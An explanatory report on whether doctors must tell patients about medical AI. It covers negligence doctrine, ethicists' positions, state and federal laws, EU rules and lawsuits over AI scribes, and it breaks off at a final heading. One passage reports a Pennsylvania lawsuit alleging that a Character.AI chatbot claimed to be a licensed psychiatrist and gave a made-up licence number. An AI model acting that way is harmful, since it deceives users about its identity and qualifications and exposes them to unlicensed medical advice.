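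Suppose the software in the unreviewed scan example classes a fast-growing cancer as a harmless nodule, and the automatic letter asks the patient to come back in three months. By then the cancer has spread. She can argue that a reasonable person would attach significance to the fact that no doctor had looked at the scan. The comparison with the absent diagnostician supports this argument, as does evidence that patients strongly prefer supervised AI. But she would have to connect the lack of review to a decision about her care, such as whether to accept the three-month wait. She would then have to show that a prudent person would have asked for a radiologist, that one was available, and that the radiologist would have recognised the cancer in time. A hospital with strong evidence that its software outperforms radiologists could contest the last point and might well win.

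In the third version, the law already requires the doctor to discuss the risks of surgery, and under the reasonable-patient standard she must also mention watching the nodule if that is a reasonable alternative. These duties apply whether the idea of surgery came from software, a textbook or a colleague. If she never mentions watching, the patient has a good claim, but it is a conventional one that doesn't depend on the software's involvement. A patient who was told all of this and chose surgery would struggle to show that the source of the recommendation was also material.

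The third version is harder to decide if the doctor left out the option of watching only because the software did. *McCulloch* allows a doctor to rule out options by exercising her clinical judgement. A doctor who simply copied the software's list has exercised little judgement, so the patient could argue that *McCulloch* shouldn't protect the doctor. A court might still side with the doctor if responsible colleagues would have drawn up the same list. Hospital rules or insurers that make the software hard to overrule would strengthen the patient's argument, because the doctor's agreement with the software would be weaker evidence of her own judgement.

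The ambient scribe adds no risk to any treatment, so informed consent law has little to do with it, although recording and privacy laws may apply. If the draft puts the nodule in the wrong lung and a surgeon relies on it, the patient has suffered malpractice. The New Jersey court in *Perna* gave operating on the wrong body part as a clear example of malpractice.

### Can surveys prove that AI is material?

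Patients' wish to be told about the use of AI doesn't by itself meet either legal test, although Robertson and colleagues took it as a sign of materiality. Materiality requires that a reasonable person would consider the fact significant when deciding, and causation requires that knowing it would have changed the decision. Causation therefore isn't met if a patient would have given the fact some weight but made the same decision.

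The Pew survey is therefore at best indirect evidence of materiality. Park's Korean experiment is more direct, because it tied the information to a decision about treatment. Cohen suggests a still better design, in which researchers would describe a treatment recommendation to two groups, tell only one about the AI, and compare how many people in each accept the recommendation. A substantial difference would be evidence of both materiality and causation. Cohen guesses that patients would care a lot when the decision is important and the AI dominates it.

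Even a perfect experiment wouldn't settle the legal question, because the reasonable patient isn't simply the average respondent. A court could find it unreasonable to refuse all care that involves a computer, no matter how many people would do so. Cohen also suspects that judges would prefer expert testimony to survey data, while legislators might be more willing to use surveys. Surveys of doctors could matter under the professional standard, since they could show what doctors tell patients about AI.

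In Britain and Australia, what a patient tells her doctor can help her legal case more than a national survey can. Suppose she asks before a scan whether a doctor will look at it, and explains that software misread her mother's scan. Her doctor then knows that she cares about this, and under the second part of the *Rogers* test, a risk can be material because it matters to the particular patient. She would still have to show that an unreviewed result carried a risk. The UK Supreme Court treated patients' questions and expressions of concern as plainly relevant, but warned against assuming that patients are unconcerned if they don't ask.

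### What an even split would prove

Suppose the patient with the unreviewed scan presents the court with Robertson and colleagues' experiment, in which 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% the AI clinic. The result is ambiguous evidence of materiality. A nearly even split could arise if everyone cared deeply but disagreed, or if nobody cared and everyone picked at random. The accuracy statement changed people's choices, so they can't all have been picking at random, but this doesn't show how many cared about having a human specialist.

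The patient would be making a poor argument on causation if she claimed that the 52.9% made it slightly more likely than not that she would have chosen the specialist. Even a clear majority wouldn't settle the matter, because a court following *Canterbury* would ask what a prudent person in her position would have done. Her scarred lungs, or the length of the wait for a radiologist, would matter more to that question than how strangers chose in an imagined case. The 47.1% wouldn't help the hospital much either. It is some evidence that a reasonable person can accept a diagnosis by AI, but not that it would be unreasonable to refuse one.

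The split proves nothing about the reviewed scan or the treatment recommendation, because in both versions the patient has a doctor who uses AI, and the experiment didn't offer such a doctor as an option.

The evidence that disclosure mattered was stronger in *Montgomery*. According to Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the doctor did not mention the risk because most women who heard about it chose a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. If most patients change their decision on hearing a fact, it is hard to deny that the fact is material, and the same pattern supports causation. With AI scribes, by contrast, a hospital could cite Kaiser Permanente's very low refusal rate to argue that disclosure rarely changes what patients do. That argument would be weaker for a scan that no doctor had read.

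A claim can fail for lack of causation even when the doctor was at fault. According to the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others (Appellants) v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent) (Scotland)*, the Scottish courts that first heard the case held that the family would have lost even if they had proved negligence, because they had not shown that, on the balance of probabilities, it caused the patient's death. Cohen expects many claims about AI to fail for the same reason, but notes that even a remote threat of liability has often led the medical profession to write new guidelines.

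## Should doctors disclose more than the law requires?

A doctor can stay within the law and still wrong a patient by not telling her about AI. Ethicists disagree about when this happens. Some think doctors should always mention AI, others think it depends on the tool, and at least one thinks there is no general duty to mention it. Some also argue that patients should be able to refuse the use of AI. On balance, the arguments support telling patients more than the courts probably require, especially when patients could act on the information, but they don't justify a notice about every tool.

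### Telling patients every time

In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) rejects the duty to disclose but calls it the received view in medical ethics. He quotes Ursin and colleagues, who wrote that not disclosing AI use "may amount to a form of deceit". In slides for a talk in Basel, the bioethicist Søren Holm (2024) says patients may need, at a minimum, a right to know that AI was involved and how. He would add several stronger rights.

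The argument that doctors deceive patients by not mentioning AI is only partly convincing, because patients assume different things. A doctor who says nothing misleads a patient who assumes that her radiologist works unaided, but not one who assumes that hospitals use software for everything.

Disclosure can also help patients in practical ways. According to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, patients who know that AI contributed to their scan are better able to ask questions, seek a second opinion and report errors. One heart patient in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* wanted to know about AI in device monitoring in order to know whom to contact if something went wrong.

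Always disclosing the use of AI is a problem because hospitals that use it typically apply it to many tasks, and patients can ignore one sentence about software much more easily than thirty. In the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried that compulsory disclosure would overwhelm patients. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for their choice of suture, and whether a doctor on call should have to disclose that she had looked something up.

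Anyone who wants doctors to mention AI but not sutures has to explain what makes AI different. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) gives a good answer for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It compares an LLM with a trainee or a substitute member of the clinical team, because patients have a recognised interest in knowing who takes a meaningful part in their care. This comparison supports disclosure when AI helps to shape a diagnosis, but much less so when a doctor uses it to quickly look up a drug dose.

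### The case against a general duty

Hatherley, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, makes a narrower claim than his title suggests. He considers only software that supports a clinician's decisions and doesn't keep learning after it is installed. He also asks only whether it is morally wrong not to tell patients about the software, and leaves open whether telling them would be wiser or better.

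Hatherley's best argument is that warning patients about risky software shifts responsibility for the danger from the hospital, the regulator and the developer to the patient, who can do least about it. Many ethicists favor such warnings because software can perform badly in a new hospital or work less well for some ethnic groups. Hatherley thinks hospitals should instead fix such software, limit its role or stop using it. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) likewise argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that a patient's consent can't excuse the use of AI that the doctor has good reason to think is faulty.

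This argument works well for bad software but less well for good software with a known weakness, such as a program that helps most patients but often misses nodules in scarred lungs. A warning adds little if the radiologist relies on the program less when a patient has scarred lungs. But if she relies on it as usual, its value to other people does not justify hiding the risk from this patient.

Hatherley also rejects the argument that AI is material to patients' decisions. He takes it from a 2020 paper by Jessica Findley and three authors of the Robertson experiment, who hold that information is probably material if hearing it would change a substantial number of consent decisions. He makes four objections:

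- Doctors needn't disclose the other things that influence them, as Cohen observed.
- Patients' preferences can't settle what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but this wouldn't oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality.
- There was no evidence that people's dislike of algorithms extends to doctors who use them.
- This dislike is irrational, so a "reasonable" patient wouldn't have it.

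Later evidence has weakened the third objection. Reis and colleagues found that people are less willing to make an appointment with a doctor who advertises the use of AI, although this is a weaker reaction than refusing a treatment. The fourth objection depends on the software being better than the doctor for the patient in question. Temsah and colleagues point out that people who are barely represented in the developers' data may have good reason to doubt the software. The example of the gay doctor does show that a preference alone can't create a duty. But honouring a preference about software usually wrongs nobody, unlike honouring a prejudice, which wrongs the doctor.

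Hatherley himself reaches the opposite conclusion in his thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2025), where he argues for a broad duty to disclose because of the risks to patients, the threat of bias and the patient's right to refuse AI. According to both the thesis and the article, respect for autonomy doesn't by itself create such a duty, as long as doctors scrutinise the software's output and take account of what the patient wants.

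A democratic argument for disclosure could succeed even if all of Hatherley's objections were sound. If most people want to know about AI use and telling them does little harm, a legislature can reasonably require disclosure, much as it can require ingredients on food labels. This is a reason to pass a law, but it doesn't show that doctors act wrongly if they don't disclose AI use before the law requires it.

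### Risk and what the patient can do

Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed a middle position in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), their proposal covers only tools with human oversight because they consider autonomous AI rare in health care. It therefore does not cover the unreviewed scan.

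Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, presents the framework as two questions. One is how great the risk of physical harm is, given the tool's own risks, the chance that errors will reach patients and how severe the harm could be. The other is whether the patient has a meaningful opportunity to act, either by opting out or by changing her behaviour in ways that serve her interests. The answers determine what the hospital should do:

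| | Patient can do little with the information | Patient can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of physical harm | Neither notification nor consent | Notification |
| High risk of physical harm | Notification | Consent |

Acting on a disclosure can be quite modest. Mello, Char and Xu suggest that a patient who knows AI drafted an email may be more likely to question something odd in it. Similarly, a daughter who knows AI wrote her mother's nursing summary may check it for mistakes and alert the next nurse to any she finds.

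Stanford Law School's essay *Consent All the Way Down* objects that few daughters have the time or medical knowledge to do this, and notes that the same paper warns of information overload. It also questions whether hospitals can judge the risks, citing a 2025 survey in which only 8% of health care organisations were very confident they could identify emerging risks from AI. A hospital that can't assess a tool will be tempted to put it in the "neither" category, which requires no work.

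The objection about the daughter seems too strong, because a notice can be useful even if only a few relatives act on it. The objection about hospitals is harder to answer. The framework depends on someone estimating how often staff catch the software's errors, and a hospital that has never measured this can easily assume staff catch nearly all of them.

Another weakness of the second question is that the hospital partly controls the answer. If the hospital offers no way to opt out, the patient can do less with the information, so a tool that would have required consent may require only a notice. It would be fairer to ask what choices the hospital could reasonably offer.

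Even so, the framework's central idea is sound, and other writers take similar positions. The law professor Sara Gerke favours "proportionate transparency" in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends telling patients when AI meaningfully influences their diagnosis or treatment, without a separate signed form for every background algorithm.

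### Refusing the AI

Holm and Thomas Ploug, who led the Danish conjoint experiment, argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. Hatherley distinguishes a weak version of this right, which covers only diagnosis and planning that AI carries out alone, from a strong version, which covers any diagnosis or planning in which AI takes part. Only the strong version applies to assistive AI.

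One of their grounds is political. A patient may fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis or that AI will take control of important institutions, and she should be able to act on that fear if it is consistent with the evidence and informed opinion. Hatherley replies that the same reasoning would give patients a right to be treated outside managed care, in which insurers control costs partly by limiting patients' choices. People have rational concerns about managed care too, but they have no such right.

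A patient's right to refuse an operation doesn't settle the matter either, because refusing AI, unlike refusing an operation, may require more work from the hospital, such as a radiologist spending longer on a scan. Temsah and colleagues make the same distinction, giving considerable weight to a patient's wish to keep their data out of an AI system and less to a demand that the hospital staff and equip a separate service without AI.

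Hatherley also points out that if X-ray and MRI machines rely on AI, hospitals would have to maintain a second set of machines for patients who refuse it. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, explain that the right requires only that a physician make the diagnosis or treatment plan, not that care be free of AI equipment. This answers much of the objection, but the boundary between equipment and diagnosis isn't always clear. For example, a scanner that uses AI to sharpen images begins to diagnose if it also circles a nodule.

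Refusal may also mean slower or worse care. Ploug and Holm accept that patients who refuse AI lose its benefits, and expect fewer people to refuse as those benefits grow. They therefore propose a right to a second opinion from either a physician or a second, independent AI. A second AI would be quick, but it might repeat the first one's mistake if both were trained on similar data. It also wouldn't help a patient who objects to any use of AI.

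A patient's right to refuse the use of AI is most defensible when it is limited. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends respecting a refusal when there is a clinically reasonable alternative, without unjustified delay or inferior care. If there is no alternative, the right has no practical effect, as *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out, and it would be more honest to tell the patient so.

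### A scribe, a sepsis alert and a cancer treatment

The four positions differ most clearly when applied to particular tools:

| Use of AI | Always disclose | Mello, Char and Xu | Hatherley | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | Tell | Consent | Outside his argument | Outside the right |
| Sepsis alert | Tell | Notification, or neither if staff reliably catch errors | No duty | Hard to honour |
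| Cancer treatment recommendation | Tell | Consent | No duty | Applies |

Mello's slides include a sample consent from the *JAMA* paper for an ambient scribe, which records the visit and drafts the doctor's note. Patients can act on the disclosure, because the doctor can switch the scribe off and type instead. The risk of physical harm is less obvious, because the doctor should catch a serious mistake in the draft before signing it. Privacy is a better reason to ask, though the question about physical harm leaves it out. The scribe may record an intimate conversation, and patients in the English fracture clinic cared most about data protection. Asking takes a few seconds and patients lose little by refusing, so doctors should ask, and should make it easy for patients to change their minds during the visit.

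**The sepsis alert.** Mello's slides describe an invented patient, Mr. Park, recovering from surgery. Every 15 minutes, software scans 60 factors in his record and alerts the nurse if his risk of sepsis reaches 25%. His illnesses and surgery have made some of his vital signs unusual, and the software misses his sepsis. By the time the nurse notices he is getting worse, he is severely ill, and he dies.

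The risk here is high and Mr. Park can do very little, so the framework recommends notification. The hospital could justify saying nothing if it believed that nurses would catch the software's misses, but his death shows the harm that can follow if that belief is wrong. Still, a notice probably would not have saved him. Spector-Bagdady and London note that neither patients nor clinicians can typically opt out of such alerts. Without this one, his nurse would have gone back to using a less accurate calculator once a shift. She needed the warning more than he did, because she could have watched him more closely had she known that the software was unreliable for patients with unusual vital signs. A line in the admission leaflet would be reasonable, but Hatherley is right that it would not replace safer use of the software.

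Suppose an AI recommends chemotherapy for a cancer patient and the oncologist is inclined to agree. A mistake could shorten the patient's life by months, and she can choose another treatment or get a second opinion. The framework therefore favors asking for her consent.

Hatherley discusses a real system of this kind, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which prioritised treatments likely to lengthen life over those likely to preserve its quality. He argues that textbooks contain such values too, and that patients are safe as long as the doctor knows the system's values and discusses the options. That condition is demanding, and an oncologist who doesn't know how the software ranks treatments can't correct for it. A patient who would rather have six good months than nine bad ones may then never find out that the software had the opposite priority. Telling her only that AI was used wouldn't help, because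 she needs to know which outcome the software prioritised.

The oncologist should also ask before running the software. Once she has seen its recommendation, she can't easily forget it, and a refusal would come too late to get the patient an independent opinion.

In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients with prostate cancer disagreed about whether they needed to know that AI was used. One said he doesn't ask a plumber what tools he uses, while another wanted to know if AI had influenced his physician's opinion. A brief mention of AI would give the second patient the information he wanted without much burden on the first.

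### Informing and steering

A doctor who asks for consent also influences the answer, as the nudge in Robertson and colleagues' experiment did. But the statement about accuracy influenced people more than the nudge did. True and relevant information can change many minds, so the size of an effect doesn't show whether a doctor is informing patients or pushing them.

A doctor informs a patient by giving the relevant facts on both sides, including those that count against the doctor's own preference. She can still make a recommendation if she explains her reasons and makes it clear that refusing is acceptable. She steers the patient if she mentions only the benefits, exaggerates the delay that a refusal would cause, or asks "you don't mind, do you?" when the AI scribe is already recording. A doctor who dislikes AI can also steer, for example by dwelling on data breaches unrelated to the tool.

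No wording is perfectly neutral, and *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* notes that the way a doctor presents the options may influence the patient. A doctor can ask herself whether the patient would feel misled on learning what she had left out. She should also mention her own interests, for example that an AI scribe saves her an hour of typing a day.

Mello's slides list six things to disclose:

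- that the organisation is using an AI tool
- what the tool does
- roughly how it works, including the clinician's role
- why the organisation believes that it improves care
- how the organisation monitors its performance, including in subgroups of patients
- what choice the patient has, if any.

The list is sensible but tilts towards acceptance, because it includes the reasons for using the tool and no explicit mention of its errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds important limitations, alternatives, the possibility of error and the handling of data. A doctor can't cover all of this for every tool, but she can pick out what bears on the patient's decision. For the cancer treatment, with invented details, she might say:

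> "Before I recommend a treatment, I'd like to use a program that compares your case with those of earlier patients. It can spot options I might miss, but it makes mistakes, and its makers tested it on few people over 80, so I'd rely on it less in your case. It ranks treatments by how long people live, but I know you also care about staying well enough to be at home. I'll check what it suggests and make my own recommendation. Your records stay within the hospital. If you'd rather I didn't use it, I'll plan your treatment with my colleagues, which takes about two days longer and won't affect the rest of your care."

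This disclosure takes less than a minute, but the doctor has to know what the program ranks, whom its makers tested it on and where the data go. If the hospital can't tell her, she should admit to the patient that she doesn't know and rely on the program less.

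## Which laws and professional rules now demand notice, consent or a doctor's decision?

Few laws require a doctor to tell a patient as much as the oncologist in that example does. Some American states now require a short notice that AI is being used, and others reserve certain decisions for a clinician. Patients usually have to consent only when software records them or a therapist uses AI. The rules vary by state because Congress has yet to pass significant legislation on AI in health care (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*).

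### Notice to patients

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. Each message must include instructions for reaching a person and a disclaimer that AI generated it. The disclaimer goes at the top of a letter or email, stays on the screen during a chat or video, and comes at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

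The act also exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed". The provider can be a nurse, and the act doesn't define how careful the review must be. It therefore doesn't require notice when a doctor approves an AI-drafted explanation of a patient's lab results, although most Americans want notice in that situation. The exemption usefully gives hospitals a reason to have someone check the drafts, but even a quick skim ends the duty to tell the patient.

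The act doesn't cover predictive AI. If a language model writes the letter about the unreviewed scan, the patient gets a disclaimer about the letter, but she gets none if the hospital uses a standard letter written by an employee. The act doesn't require the hospital to tell her in either case that nobody looked at the scan. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) confirms that the Medical Practice Act, the state's main law on doctors, doesn't require them to notify patients about AI.

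Texas requires more under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, which took effect in September 2025. Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must disclose this to their patients, including when they use software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment from the patient's record. They must also review all records created with AI, so in Texas a doctor's review doesn't replace the notice. But the act doesn't specify when or how to tell patients, or what to tell them beyond the fact that AI is in use, and it gives patients no right to refuse.

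A second Texas act, HB 149, has applied since January 2026. According to the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a provider must give the patient a clear notice in plain language no later than the first day of the service or treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The provider can give this notice through a link to a web page.

It is less clear which tools HB 149 covers. The health care clause applies whenever AI "is used in relation to" a service or treatment, which would include a sepsis alert that the patient never sees. But the required notice tells people that they are *interacting* with AI. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* takes the narrower view that the duty applies when the patient interacts with the system. That reading would exclude most hospital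 AI. A cautious hospital could give every patient the notice on admission, but this would tell the patient with the nodule very little about her scan.

Patients can't sue under HB 149. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, after giving the provider 60 days to fix the problem. A licensing agency can add sanctions if the attorney general recommends them. The attorney general and licensing agencies also enforce SB 1188. That act sets maximum fines of $5,000 to $250,000 for different kinds of violation, though the Texas Medical Association presents these figures as the range of the fines themselves. A doctor who negligently forgets to mention AI faces at most $5,000 for each violation.

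Utah's rules mainly cover AI that interacts with people. Mental health chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and licensed professionals must disclose their use of generative AI in high-risk interactions, such as when it collects health information and gives medical advice. A radiologist's software would normally fall outside these rules because it doesn't interact with the patient.

In 2026, Louisiana and Rhode Island added notice requirements for ambient scribes. Louisiana requires a spoken disclosure before the recording starts, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens in on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. Rhode Island requires notice to the patient and a review of the note. A spoken notice is harder to miss than a sign in the waiting room, and it lets the patient object before she says anything private.

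A 2024 Colorado law would have given patients much more, but it never took effect. As PYMNTS described it, the law would have required a hospital to explain what data an AI had used in a decision that harmed a patient's care, and to offer an appeal. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the suit, and the legislature replaced the law in May. The new version exempts most activities of health care providers covered by the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, but not their decisions about who qualifies for financial assistance.

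### A decision by a clinician

Many of the laws that require a human decision apply to insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a physician or another qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. Health insurers may use AI in that review, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

Several states passed similar laws in 2026, mostly on prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Silverboard and colleagues describe four versions:

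- Alabama's SB 63, in force since October 2026, requires insurers that use AI to base decisions on the patient's own medical history and circumstances.
- Washington's SB 5395 bans insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care, and allows only qualified health professionals to make adverse decisions.
- Georgia's SB 544, which takes effect in January 2027, lets AI take part in decisions but requires a licensed provider to review and approve every denial.
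- Utah's SB 319, also effective in January 2027, requires professionals to deny care on their own medical judgement, independently of the AI's recommendation. Insurers must also disclose whether they use AI in these reviews.

Utah's wording is the most demanding. An insurer might satisfy a ban on relying "solely" on AI by having a doctor click through a list of proposed denials, but that wouldn't count as independent judgement. The Utah rule still depends on someone being able to tell from the insurer's records whether the doctor made an independent judgement. Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter how many adverse decisions they made and whether they used AI in making them, which would at least reveal a sudden jump in denials.

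These laws mainly restrict denials, so an insurer can generally still let software approve a claim by itself. That is reasonable, because a patient loses little when software approves payment for what her doctor ordered. But the laws don't regulate the doctor's order. If the doctor's own software led the doctor to order the wrong treatment, the insurer's reviewer may never look at it.

Laws on therapy regulate the use of AI in the care itself. In August 2025, Illinois adopted a law that lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative and supplementary work but reserves therapeutic decisions for people. Maine and Colorado followed with similar laws in 2026. According to Manatt Health, professionals in both states remain responsible for all AI-assisted work and can't let software conduct therapy with a client or produce a treatment plan that they don't review. Vermont is more permissive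 and allows AI tools that comply with HIPAA if the professional reviews and approves the services.

Governor Newsom signed AB 1979, California's law on clinical AI, on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to use independent professional judgement when AI informs a patient's care. They also can't let AI perform any clinical function on its own if that function legally requires a licence.

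The second rule may do more for patients. If interpreting a chest scan requires a licence, a California hospital can't legally leave the interpretation to software. The first rule protects only the clinician's ability to overrule the software, so a radiologist who never does so still complies, and so does her hospital. Neither rule requires anyone to tell the patient about the software or gives her a right to refuse it.

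Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575. Its April version would have required hospitals to tell staff who use decision-support software that they may override it, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). Manatt Health adds that the bill would have stopped AI companies from escaping liability by blaming a clinician who failed to override the software. Together, these provisions would have strengthened clinicians' independence in practice by making sure they knew they could overrule the software and by making it harder to shift blame onto them. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Newsom praised the aims of the bills he vetoed and urged the legislature to return to them.

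Older licensing laws can also restrict autonomous AI. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence, after one of its chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. The state doesn't have to show that the chatbot injured anyone. No court had ruled on the claim when Manatt Health described the case.

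Utah has moved in the other direction. Besides the acne and refill pilots, it has let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions with AI since January 2026. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. In the third phase, they review only 5–10% each month. In April the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted it. State officials refused, pointing out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was true of the first phase, but the board's concern about who should oversee refills applies much more strongly to the third.

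### Consent to being recorded

Ambient scribes are subject to laws much older than the software. According to Mondaq's *Ready, Set, Press Pause*, more than a dozen states require everyone in a conversation to consent before anyone records it. In other states, and under the federal Wiretap Act, one participant's consent is normally enough, and that participant can be the doctor. HIPAA has no specific rule on telling patients about AI scribes.

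In a state that requires all-party consent, the patient can stop the recording by refusing. Any relatives she brings have to agree too. If she changes her mind halfway through, the clinic has to decide what to do with the part it has already recorded.

Patients have sued at least four groups of health care providers over scribes, all of which allegedly used software from the company Abridge:

| Defendant | Court | Main allegation | Stage |
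|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp HealthCare | A court in San Diego | Recorded visits without explicit written consent | Pending when reported |
| Sutter Health and MemorialCare | Federal court in California | Gave no clear notice that AI would record visits and send them to outside systems | Proposed class action, filed April 8, 2026 |
| Allegheny Health Network and its parent, Highmark Health | Pennsylvania state court | Mentioned the tool but not that Abridge would receive the conversations and could keep them for commercial purposes | Proposed class action, reported November 4, 2026 |
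| Dayton Children's Hospital | Federal court in Ohio | Recorded children's visits without meaningful notice, while Abridge used the data to improve its models | Proposed class action, filed November 20, 2026; response due December 14 |

In a proposed class action, a few people ask to sue on behalf of many others. The allegations may be wrong, and Sharp has declined to discuss them while the case continues.

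The Allegheny case is the most useful for hospitals that already tell patients about their scribes. According to National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room*, the patient complains about what the notice left out. If she wins, a notice saying only that "we use an AI tool" may not be enough for valid consent, because she agreed to a tool that would help with her doctor's typing without knowing that a company could keep her words.

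The Dayton case may be harder for the patients, because Ohio generally lets one participant consent to a recording. The federal Wiretap Act has the same rule, except when a person records in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The mother also claims breach of confidence, invasion of privacy and breach of contract, according to National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI*. These claims could matter even if the recording was legal, because they concern where the conversation went afterwards.

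In her complaint, quoted in WHIO-TV's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026), she argues that by not telling patients, the hospital avoided the delays and refusals that disclosure would have caused. Kaiser Permanente's experience suggests that few patients would have refused, which weakens both the alleged motive and any excuse for not asking. Abridge advises clinicians to ask patients for consent and provides sample wording, according to ICT&health's *Rechtszaak VS over mogelijke privacy schending AI-verslaglegging*, a Dutch article on the Sharp case.

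Recording laws give patients a better chance in court than the law on undisclosed medical risks, because a patient who was illegally recorded doesn't have to show that the note-writing software injured her or that she would have refused treatment. This may explain why the first lawsuits over undisclosed AI in the consulting room concern such software.

Therapy rules go further and require consent specifically to AI. Colorado requires written consent before a psychotherapist uses AI to record or transcribe a session. Maine's rule also requires consent for recorded sessions and lists what the therapist should tell the client first: the tool's purpose, and how the therapist will store, keep and delete the data and use them for training. Arizona's rule for behavioural health professionals, which takes effect in January 2027, requires documented informed consent before any service that involves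 AI, recorded or not.

A client who says no to the recording has an opt-out only if the therapist will still see her.

### When the FDA regulates the software

The main federal rule on physician control is in device law. The 21st Century Cures Act (2016) exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional and let her independently review the basis for them, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. It also must not analyse medical images, so software that flags a nodule on a scan is still a device. A program that suggests treatments from the patient's notes may be exempt.

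This exemption depends on how the developer designs the software and intends doctors to use it. It doesn't require any particular doctor to review anything, and it gives patients neither notice nor a choice. The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That makes sense when the guidelines leave one option, but otherwise a doctor who sees a single recommendation has to think of the alternatives herself.

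Another federal proposal could make it harder for doctors to find out what went into a risk score, and so to review its basis independently. The health department's IT office wants to remove a requirement for "model cards", which describe the AI in certified record systems. The office had not finalized the change when Manatt Health last reported on it, in the summer of 2026.

The FDA also does not require a clinician to make every decision. In June 2026, the company UpDoc announced that the agency had cleared its AI to talk directly with patients between appointments and adjust their doses within limits set by their clinician. State law partly determines whether a hospital may use such a product without closer review.

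### Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a stronger right than most American laws, but only against decisions made entirely by machine. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data. If the organisation relies on consent or a contract, she can still ask for a person to step in, give her point of view and contest the outcome.

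The patient with the unreviewed scan could argue that a three-month wait for another scan affects her significantly. If she is right, the hospital would need a legal basis for letting the software decide. Article 22 normally wouldn't cover the patient with the reviewed scan, because a radiologist made the decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a hospital couldn't avoid Article 22 by having a doctor sign whatever the software recommends.

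The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include much diagnostic software. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, stay aware that they may trust them too much, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Neither article requires a doctor to review every result.

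The Act's rights for patients cover only some uses of AI. The duty in Article 26 to inform people, and the right in Article 86 to an explanation of the AI's role in a harmful decision, apply to systems on a list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for health care. Medical devices are high-risk under a different part of the Act. A patient sorted by AI in an emergency department may therefore have a right to be told and to get an explanation, while a patient whose chest scan is analysed by AI may have neither right under these articles.

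The Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July 2026, postponed all of these high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### What the professions ask of doctors

Professional guidance generally demands more of doctors than the statutes do, but it is harder to enforce. The American Medical Association's principles call for disclosure when AI directly affects patient care or medical decisions. That would cover the reviewed scan even in states without a notice law.

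The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, adopted recommendations in 2024 that hold physicians responsible for how they respond to AI advice. State boards can use this guidance when judging a doctor's conduct, so it carries more weight than ordinary advice. California's board already judges doctors who use AI by the usual standard of what a reasonably careful physician would have done in the same circumstances.

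The World Medical Association likewise wants AI to support physicians' judgement without replacing it. In Britain, the General Medical Council's guidance on consent already covers patients' questions about AI, because it requires doctors to answer all patients' questions honestly. It also directs doctors to find out what matters to the patient, which could include whether software reads her scans.

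### Who gets a choice

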